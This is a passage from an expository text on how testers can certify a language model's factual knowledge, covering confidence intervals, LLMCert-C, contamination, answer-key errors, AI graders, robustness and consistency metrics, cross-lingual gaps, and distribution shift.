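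Rare failures are also hard to find, so a short test can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in ten million answers. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model's true probability of producing harmful output is small, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit often stays at zero unless the number of samples is extremely large.

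Language models make large tests faster to run. A model that takes one second per question could answer three million in about five weeks, and many copies running in parallel could finish in an afternoon. Looking back at its authors' earlier argument, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that the argument had never set a fixed numerical limit. It adds that once testing is easy, other doubts matter more, including whether the *test oracle*, which decides whether an output is correct, is completely trustworthy. If an expert needs one minute to check each answer, checking three million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

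### LLMCert-C

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) presents LLMCert-C, a method that applies Clopper-Pearson intervals to question answering. It produces certificates, which give bounds on a system's rate of correct answers over a specified set of cases, at a given confidence level.

The questions come from a *knowledge graph*, a database in which each node stands for a thing and each link for a relation between two things. One of the graphs was Wikidata5m, which has about five million nodes, each with the opening text of a Wikipedia page and a list of alternative names. The researchers removed relations that tend to make questions ambiguous, such as "part of". They also removed any link unless they could find a sentence in one node's text that mentioned the other node.

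To produce one question, a program starts at a fixed node and follows a random path of links. For example, a path can start at Chandler Bing, a character in the television series *Friends*, go to the actor who played him, and end at the actor's date of birth. The program turns the path into a question, using randomly chosen names for the items and relations, and rejects paths that lead to more than one answer. It picks the path's length first so that short paths, which are more numerous, don't dominate the questions.

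The program then writes the rest of the prompt, which includes text about each item on the path, some worked examples, and a list of possible answers, only one of which is correct. In the harder version, the program also shuffles the text and adds distracting passages about items that have the same relation to something on the path but do not lead to the answer. For instance, if the path runs through one founder of a company, a distracting passage might describe another founder.

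The model picks an answer, and a simple program checks whether it matches any of the accepted names for the last item on the path. After 250 such questions, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of correct answers over all prompts that could be generated from that starting node. Producing one certificate took 10 to 20 minutes.

The researchers did this for 50 starting nodes in Wikidata5m and averaged the limits. For comparison, they gave each model 50 fixed questions per starting node, without shuffling or distracting text.

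| Model | Score on fixed questions | Average bounds without distractors | Average bounds with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.38 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures don't show what current systems can do, but they do show how much a certificate depends on the set of prompts. GPT-4o scored 88% on the fixed questions, near the top of its interval without distractors and well above its interval with them. Chaudhary and colleagues write that the upper bounds with distractors were consistently below the lower bounds without them. That is true of GPT-4o on these questions, but in their own figures the intervals overlap for the smallest Llama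 model, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions from a medical graph. The harder version both shuffled the text and added to it, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

The averages need some care too, because the 95% guarantee applies to each certificate separately. Two or three out of 50 certificates could miss the true rate even if the method worked as intended. Dividing the error allowance by 50 would have given 95% confidence that all 50 were right at once, but it would have made every interval wider.

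The main limitation for the certification argument is that the prompts supply the relevant text. A model can find the actor's date of birth by reading the passages, even if it stored nothing about the actor in training. The researchers included the text partly to reduce dependence on stored facts, because they wanted to measure comprehension. LLMCert-C therefore mainly certifies that a model can find and combine facts in a text. To certify stored facts, a tester could keep the graph as the answer key but remove the passages and the list of possible answers from the prompts.

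Several later projects have extended the method. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for describing a set of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. The paper lists other certificates that researchers have produced, covering bias, dangerous answers in long conversations, and AI agents' choice of tools. It also certified failures, finding, for example, with 95% confidence that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a set of adversarial prompts.

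Strict guarantees still require many samples. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tried to certify limits on the error rates of small models that could pass difficult questions to someone else. With a limit of 20%, one model qualified on a set of science questions while answering 99.8% of them, and its error rate on separate test questions was 8.1%. With a limit of 10%, no model qualified on any set of questions, which the paper gives as an example of how many samples are needed.

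### What voids the guarantee

The formula gives an interval for any k and n, however the testers obtained them. Its guarantee holds only if the questions are independent random draws from the range and were not used to build or choose the system.

*Reusing a test set.* Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true rate of 90%, and tests them all on 100 questions. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will typically score about 95% by luck. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score has used the same questions to choose the model and to measure it. Grote and colleagues call this "double dipping", and conclude that a developer can use a test set only once, after settling on the final version.

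A developer can reuse test questions to a limited extent by holding each candidate to a stricter standard. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) compares a fixed list of N candidates on the same data and divides the allowed chance of a wrong conclusion by N. With 20 candidates, an allowance of 5% becomes 0.25% for each. A perfect score on n questions then limits the error rate to about 6/n instead of 3/n, so the developer needs about 600 perfect answers to support "under 1%". This works only if the developer fixes the list beforehand. If each new version is a response to the last set of results, as often happens, dividing by N no longer covers everything the developer might have tried.

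*Test questions seen in training.* A language model's training data may include published tests and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The model may then do better on those test questions than on the rest of the range. Having seen the *fact* in training is fine, since that is how a model comes to store that Canberra is Australia's capital. Suppose 100 of 200 test questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the others. It scores 90%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 85% to 94%. If the range is large and mostly unseen, the true rate is close to 80%, which is outside the interval.

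Generating new questions, as LLMCert-C does, makes it less likely that a model has seen the exact prompts. Testers can also keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a program that runs models on data their developers never see, although it began with only three tests and results from one model. When questions are secret, outsiders can't inspect them or the answer key and must trust the organization that holds them.

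*Samples that are not random.* If testers write down whatever questions occur to them, they will probably ask about France more often than about Kiribati, and no formula can tell them how far the result is from the true rate. Draws can also fail to be independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about each passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Similarly, 200 questions about capitals might consist of ten questions about each of 20 countries. A standard correction for such clusters is

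effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of questions in each cluster and r is the correlation between answers within a cluster. If r is 0.5, the 200 questions are worth only 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36 independent ones. Asking for the capital of Australia in a thousand different wordings can show whether the answer is stable, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence about other countries.

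### Errors in the answer key

Testers compare a system's answers with an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct, and the key may contain mistakes. Writing a key takes some care even for capital cities. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the government sits in La Paz. Kazakhstan's capital changed its name from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back again in 2022, so a tester using a key written in 2020 would mark the correct answer wrong today.

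If the answer key is wrong for a share c of the test questions, the score can differ from the real proportion of true answers by as much as c in either direction. If c is 2%, a system that answers every question truthfully will score 98%, and a system that scores 98% may have answered anywhere from 96% to 100% of the questions truthfully. Asking more questions does not reduce this uncertainty, because a larger test with the same kind of key has the same share of errors. Key errors therefore limit the reliability that a test can show. To support an error rate under one in a million, the testers would need a key with an even lower error rate.

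A perfect score can be a bad sign. If a system agrees with the answer key on every question, including the 2% where the key is wrong, it has probably learned from the same mistaken source. This could happen if the key came from an online encyclopedia that was also in the training data. LLMCert-C has a similar weakness because it assumes that a sentence mentioning two linked items supports the link between them. This matters less for a reading test, but it would matter a great deal if testers used the same graph to certify stored facts.

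Testers can measure the answer key's error rate the same way they measure the system's. If experts check 300 randomly chosen entries against good sources and find no mistakes, the rule of three puts the key's error rate below about 1%. In the capitals test, subtracting this 1% from the one-sided lower limit of 95.5% gives 94.5%. Each limit can fail 5% of the time, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

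Checking only the questions that the system apparently got wrong finds the answer key errors that lowered the score but misses those that raised it, so the corrected score will tend to be too high. NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and suggests that its estimates of each question's difficulty can help identify problematic questions. But if all the language models make the same mistake as the answer key, the question will look easy and testers will have no reason to check it.

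### Scoring by another AI system

Because checking answers by hand is slow, testers often use a second AI system to do it. If this grader has an accurate answer key and only needs to recognize that "the city of Canberra" matches "Canberra", it will probably make few mistakes, and people can check a sample of its grades. Without a key, the grader has to judge for itself whether an answer is true, so it uses its own beliefs, or whatever it has in place of beliefs, as the key.

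In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar situation as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has never checked it and has no evidence that it works. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and trusts it, so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

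Every step seems to use a reliable process: looking at a gauge, trusting a gauge that works, simple deduction, and generalizing from many cases. A simple reliabilist theory therefore implies that Roxanne now knows that the gauge is reliable. But Roxanne never checked the gauge against anything else, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. Vogel took this to show that reliabilism makes such knowledge far too easy to get, an objection philosophers call *bootstrapping*. A reliabilist can reply that Roxanne's procedure as a whole is unreliable, because it would approve any gauge, good or bad. But the reliabilist then needs a reason to judge the procedure as a whole instead of step by step, which raises the generality problem again.

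The Roxanne example shows the problem with a test that cannot be failed, whether or not it is a good objection to reliabilism. A model that grades its own answers by asking itself the same questions again has the same problem. Using a different model as the grader helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a system answers 10% of questions wrongly, and the grader accepts 60% of those wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes. If the grader makes no other errors, the system scores 96% although only 90% of its answers are correct.

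Shared mistakes are likely even between systems that different teams built separately. Littlewood and Strigini discuss running several independently written versions of a program so that one can catch another's faults. In experiments, the combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For language models, training on much the same text is a further reason for shared failures. To measure how serious the problem is, testers can have people with good sources re-mark a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it marked correct.

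### Systems that outperform their examiners

An answer key written by people works well when they know the subject better than the system does. If the system knows more, many of the disagreements may be mistakes in the key, and the score mostly measures how often the system agrees with the people who wrote it.

However, the examiners do not have to be better than the system under equal conditions. They can spend a week in a library on a question that the system may answer in seconds. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding the two numbers was very hard, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof.

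Examiners can also start with the answer and build the question around it, as LLMCert-C does by following a path through a graph and then hiding the end of the path. They then know the answer even if the question is too hard for them to answer unaided. For predictions, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's house prices, examiners can wait and grade the forecast against the actual outcome, so they don't need to be good forecasters themselves.

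These methods all favor particular kinds of questions. Many other questions, such as why a war began or what an ambiguous passage in an ancient text means, have no independent check. If testers leave these out, their certificate covers only the questions they could check. Suppose the checkable questions make up 80% of the range, and the system's true rate of correct answers on them is 99%. Its rate over the whole range could be anywhere from 0.8 × 99% = 79.2%, if it is always wrong on the rest, to 99.2%, if it is always right on them. Testing more of the checkable questions would not narrow this gap.

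## Testing the same fact under changed conditions

The fourth premise of the certification argument is that the system's rate of correct answers stays high when the testers vary the conditions. A test that asks about each country once, in one wording, can't show this. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a language model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Many researchers have nevertheless credited a model with knowing a fact if it completed one such sentence correctly.

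### What robustness means

Calling a system "robust" is informative only if we specify what stays stable and under which changes. A *target* is robust to a *modifier* if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, when the modifier changes in stated ways. In the capitals test, the target could be the rate of correct answers, the modifier the wording, and the changes any rewording a pupil might type. If the tolerance is two percentage points, a model that scores 98% on the original wording must score at least 96% on the rewordings. A model that meets this standard might still do much worse when the questions are in Turkish.

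The tester has to change the modifier and hold everything else fixed. Comparing questions from English-speaking users with questions from Turkish-speaking users would not show the effect of language, because the two groups may ask about different things.

A system's overall accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* put 376 questions to four chatbots and then asked, "Are you sure?" ChatGPT changed 22 of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.53 percentage points, or two questions. Grok changed 30 answers with the same net loss. A test of whether a system knows a particular fact should therefore track its answers about that fact as well as its overall accuracy.

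Testers can vary the conditions in at least six ways:

| What changes | Example | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat) | The same question in eight fresh sessions | Share of questions answered correctly every time |
| Wording | "whats australias capital city again" | Average and worst success over the wordings |
| Language | "¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?" | Share of facts right in English but wrong in Spanish |
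| Surrounding text | A sentence about Australian beaches before the question | Distance between the answers with and without the text |
| Answer options | "None of the other answers" in place of "Canberra" | Drop in accuracy |
| The question itself | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | Success on questions about what follows from the fact |

### Repeated runs

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always takes the word it rates most probable. Runs can still differ at zero because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. That order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

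Suppose a system answers a question correctly in 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight is 1 − 0.1⁸, which is almost certainty. Evaluators call these two quantities pass^8 and pass@8, and a developer who reports only pass@8 can make an erratic system look excellent.

The 43% figure applies to a whole test only if every question has the same 90% success rate. If a system always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, its average is still 90%, but the share of questions it answers correctly eight times in a row is also 90%. If it always answers half the questions correctly and answers each of the others correctly 80% of the time, its average is again 90%, and the share with eight correct answers is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or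 about 58%.

Runs can also affect each other, or fail for a shared reason. A model that is asked eight times in one conversation can see its earlier answers and may repeat them. If it relies on a search tool that is down for an hour, every run in that hour may fail. Starting a new session for each run and spreading the runs over time reduces both problems.

Two systems that both score 90% on questions about capitals may differ in what they know. A system that is always right about 90% of capitals may know those capitals. If a system is instead right about every capital 90% of the time, each of its correct answers could easily have been false.

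Some published figures for consistency only restate accuracy. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* ran each question 10 times on five models. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest accuracy, 87%, and the lowest standard deviation, given as 0.34%, and treats this as a sign of consistent performance. But any set of right-or-wrong marks with an average of 0.87 has a standard deviation of √(0.87 × 0.13), or 0.34, however often the model changed its answers. The standard deviations for the other four models also follow almost exactly from their accuracies.

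### Rabanser and colleagues on AI agents

A better measure looks at each question separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Their formula for *outcome consistency* is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

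An earlier version of the paper mistakenly divided the variance by p(1 − p) instead of by 1/4, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reprints that formula. Dividing by p(1 − p) cancels out what the score should measure, so a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split get practically the same score.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions:

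- *Consistency* is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase their instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

The overall reliability score averages the first three and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. "Reliability" here is broader than the proportion of true answers, which is closer to what Rabanser and colleagues call accuracy.

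The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The other 24 were excluded because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where that setting was available. Each agent also attempted five paraphrases of every task, written by GPT-4o.

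Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the instructions were rephrased.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of capability, but outcome consistency is not completely independent of accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%. A model that gets 98% of questions about capitals right must therefore be fairly consistent, while a model that often fails at hard tasks can be much less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly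 accurate system would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that one of two equally accurate agents may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably.

### Changes of wording

The paraphrases in that study imitated how people type. One GAIA-style question is about the latest census population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase drops the capital letters, shortens "please" to "pls" and leaves the sentence unfinished, but has the same answer.

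Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in each version scores 1, even if it solves different tasks each time. Lassiter and Bent list a stricter measure, worst-case success, which counts a task only if the system succeeds in every version. If a model correctly answers "Canberra" to four of five wordings of a question, its average success on that fact is 80% and its worst-case success is zero.

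When a model answers a question correctly but gets an equivalent wording wrong, the failure is hard to interpret. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which studies such cases, suggests that the model may know the fact but fail to answer consistently. The paper treats this inconsistency as a practical signal because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows something.

The paraphrase may also be faulty. Testers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) warn in *Is This Your Final Answer?* that these can change a question's meaning. For example, if "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes "Which city is Australia's main city?", "Sydney" is a reasonable answer. A person has to check that the original answer is still correct for the paraphrase.

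### Irrelevant and misleading text

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the question as it is and putting a neutral sentence in front of it. For example, they precede a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 with the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and calculate

consistency = 1 − D(answers without added text, answers with added text)

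where D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and 10 more models on one of these. Stable answers were more likely to be correct. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher on the new consistency measure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC, and chance level is 50%. The AUROC was 79% for agreement among repeated runs and 77% for agreement among paraphrases. On high school statistics questions, however, the new measure reached only 60%.

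Text that bears on the answer has a much larger effect, as LLMCert-C showed with distracting passages in reading questions. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 runs. Adding interfering text reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other AI agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

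Xu and colleagues conclude that perfect agreement across runs does not show a robust belief. Their experiments are modeled on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers. But what other people say is often good evidence, so if five colleagues told you that your answer was wrong, it might be reasonable to change your mind, even if you had known the answer. A fairer test of stability is another condition in the same study, where the other agents give the model no reason to change its answer. They only state true facts about a similar person, such as Leibniz when the right answer is Newton.

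### Changes of language

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages. All eight models did better in English than in the other languages. The average gap was 0.046 in AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one. The gap was widest for the smallest models. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing.

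They also report the share of claims that a model judged correctly in English but wrongly in another language, which averaged 15.7%. This share excludes claims that the model gets wrong in both languages, so it could fall because the model got more claims wrong in English. Testers should therefore read it alongside accuracy.

The models often contained information that their answers did not reflect. Ahmad and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate true claims from false ones. Outside English, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.910, against 0.823 for the models' own answers. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe reached 0.871. Mathematically aligning each language's activations with the English ones, without changing the model's weights, closed 75% of the gap on average and cut the share of claims lost from 15.7% to 12.3%.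 The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in today's leading systems.

For open questions, testers can compare the whole spread of answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled each of four models repeatedly, translated the answers into English and calculated the *Jensen-Shannon distance* between languages:

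distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

P and Q are the shares of each answer in the two languages, and M is their average. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two languages have no answer in common. If a model always answers "Canberra" in English but splits evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney" in Bulgarian, the distance is about 0.56. All four models gave systematically unstable answers across languages.

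Testers should include false statements too. *SWORD* (2026) gave five models 500 facts, each with four distorted versions that the models should have rejected. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, accuracy in Asian languages fell further on shuffled, false statements than on true ones. A test with only true statements would have understated the difference between languages.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* that models can recover some missing facts by switching languages. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 17 languages. On questions about facts that had a Wikipedia article in only one of those languages, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points when a model first considered where a fact came from and then chose a language to reason in, compared with 6 points when it reasoned in the language of the question.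 The models had no outside information in either case, so the extra correct answers came from something they already stored.

### Altered answer options

Multiple-choice tests can be changed in another way. Leading models do very well on unaltered professional exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. A model could get some of these questions right by recognizing a familiar option, without working out why it is correct.

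*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a test for this. The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, and the researchers kept the 68 questions where it was. In one of them, the original answer had been "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needed no treatment. The researchers gave six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, both versions of the 68 questions and told them to reason step by step.

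A model that knows why each remaining option is wrong should still succeed, while a model that looks for the familiar option will not find it. However, a drop in accuracy could also come from the harder format, because a doctor has to rule out every alternative to choose "None of the other answers" but only needs to recognize one good option to choose "Reassurance". Giving the altered questions to doctors as well would show how much of the drop to expect from people who know the medicine. With only 68 questions, a score of 80% is also uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

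### What follows from the fact

Someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital should also be able to say that Sydney is not. Fierro and colleagues use such connections to turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into test protocols:

| Definition | What the tester checks, for a true statement p |
|---|---|
| True belief | The model is confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that rules p out |
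| Justified true belief | The model is confident of p, and the tester can trace p to training data that states it or to sound reasoning |
| Knowledge as basic | The model's store of knowledge contains p |
| Intellectual virtue | The model is confident of p only because of a process aimed at truth, such as drawing on data it can tell is reliable |
| Useful prediction | The same as for true belief, but only for relevant consequences and only with high probability |

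Fierro and colleagues advise against the third definition because, if a model's "store of knowledge" is just whatever it states, knowledge is no different from belief. They admit nobody yet knows how to test a model for intellectual virtue.

In a trial of some of the protocols using the statement "Platypuses are mammals", the small model Llama-3-8B agreed with the statement and said that platypuses have fur and lay eggs. But when asked whether mammals lay eggs, it said no. Its two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief test.

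The model passes the justified-true-belief test. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly defined a mammal, listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals, and noted that platypuses are unusual. The researchers judge that the model also passes the useful-prediction test, because its answer about mammals is right most of the time. The same answers therefore count as knowledge under two definitions but not under a third.

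The contradiction is less clear than it looks, because "No" is a natural answer to "Do mammals lay eggs?" Such sentences describe what is typical, which is why people say that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't. "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a better question. The true-belief test is also too strict for people. Anyone who believed everything that follows from the basic rules of arithmetic would believe every theorem that mathematicians can prove from them. Limiting the test to relevant consequences makes it possible to pass, but the tester then has to decide which consequences are relevant, which is another version of the problem of choosing the range of cases.

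Xu and colleagues turn the same idea into a score:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the model's success rate on the main question and p₁ to pₘ are its success rates on m related questions. If a model always answers "Canberra" to the main question and gets four related questions right in 100%, 100%, 80% and 50% of runs, its score is 0.4^(1/4), or about 0.80. If it always fails one related question, its score is 0.

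This score helped predict which answers would stay correct under interference. Xu and colleagues took questions that a model always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores against the 35% with the lowest. When other agents interfered, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the high-scoring questions and by 28.8% on the low-scoring ones. Three other models showed similar differences. But some of the related questions shared only a topic with the original question. A person can know that Canberra is Australia's capital without knowing who designed it, so a low score may reflect limited knowledge about Canberra rather than ignorance that it is the capital.

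### Consistent errors

A system can give perfectly consistent answers without knowing the fact being tested. Suppose it answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, across a thousand runs and eight languages, and adds that Australia's parliament meets there. Its outcome consistency is 1, and the Jensen-Shannon distance between its answer distributions in different languages is 0. Its answers also agree with each other, but they are wrong because the capital is Canberra.

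Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters for consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that a model repeated, though perhaps in different words, in all of 15 further samples. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

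A popular way to detect errors is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings vary. This method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. On consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance overall, because these wrong answers vary as little as consistent correct ones. A second model can help detect consistent errors, since Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

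Wu and colleagues found the same pattern at the level of whole tests. Their 16 models gave stable wrong answers to some high school statistics questions, perhaps because the models had learned a common misconception. Stable answers are more often correct on average, so consistency is useful for deciding what to check, but it can't replace an answer key. The fourth premise therefore requires the rate of *correct* answers to stay high.

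### How much variation knowledge requires

People also fail when questions are asked in unusual ways. Someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital may say "Sydney" in a quiz with a countdown, and may have no answer if the question is in Turkish. Few would conclude that this person doesn't know the capital. If knowledge required a correct answer under every variation, nobody would know anything. Even a system that is right 98% of the time under each of 100 variations would answer correctly under all of them only 13% of the time, if its errors were independent.

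The reason an answer changed matters. A person who can't read Turkish doesn't understand a question written in it, and a tester can check for this by asking some very easy questions in the same language. A person who gives way to five confident colleagues may be responding sensibly to new evidence. It is more worrying if a system understands the question, receives no new evidence, and still changes its answer because of a missing capital letter or a remark about beaches, since neither affects which city is the capital.

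Even that may show only that the system can't always retrieve what it has stored. People often fail to recall a name until someone gives them a hint, and the results from Ahmad and Diskind suggest that something similar happens in language models. A reliabilist can accept this and say that the model is reliable when answering in English but not in Arabic. An Arabic speaker who asks the model for a fact still gets a poor answer, even if the model has stored the fact.

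A reliabilist treats rewordings and translations as more test cases to include or leave out. A school that needs answers in English can leave out questions in Arabic, but it should include misspelled questions. The tester still has to report results for each fact, because a 98% average over all wordings could mean that the system is always right about 98% of capital cities, or that it is right about every capital in 98% of the wordings.

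Human performance would be a reasonable guide to how large a drop in accuracy to tolerate. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly, but Rabanser and colleagues gave their paraphrases only to AI agents, so it is unclear how much human accuracy would also have dropped.

For the capitals test, the designer could specify five wordings of each question and three fresh runs of each wording, and pass the system on a capital if at least 14 of the 15 answers are correct. If the answers are independent, a system that is right about a capital 98% of the time would pass in about 96% of tests. One that is right only 90% of the time would still pass in about 55%, so the designer would need more wordings or more runs to distinguish the two systems.

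## Carrying a test result over to real use

The fifth premise of the certification argument is that the system's rate of correct answers holds in real use. A test covers questions already chosen and asked, but anyone who says that a system knows the world's capitals expects it to answer future questions too. The tester also has an answer key, which users lack. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people who had the true answers when making a decision would not need the AI's predictions.

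A system with a good record can fail as soon as conditions change. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight in 1996. Its navigation software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4 and in the tests for Ariane 5. During the flight, the software had to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767, and the number was too large because Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4. The failure came from using working software in conditions that its record did not cover, not from a worn-out part.

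### Changes in the questions and in the world

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained or tested on and the mix it handles in use. The statistical guarantees for a test result apply only to cases from the same source as the test questions, so they no longer hold when the mix shifts.

A shift is easiest to handle when users ask the same kinds of question in different proportions. Testers can then reweight the results. In the capitals test, reweighting so that half of the questions concerned countries like Australia lowered the rate from 98% to 95%. This correction works only for kinds of question that the test included.

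No such correction is possible if the right answers change. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms lost much of their predictive value as the virus mutated. A program that had learned to diagnose the disease from those symptoms would have become less accurate even if the same patients had come back with the same complaints.

The pandemic also made models of shopping less reliable. Retailers had trained demand models on years of fairly steady toilet paper and face mask sales, and the forecasts failed when people suddenly stocked up in early 2020. Fraud detectors often treat an abrupt change in spending as a warning sign, so honest customers who moved all their shopping online could look fraudulent. Testing these models on more purchases from 2019 would not have revealed the problem.

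Language models have a similar difficulty with facts that change after training. If a share f of the facts changes each year and the system learns nothing new, a success rate of r falls after t years to about

r × (1 − f)ᵗ

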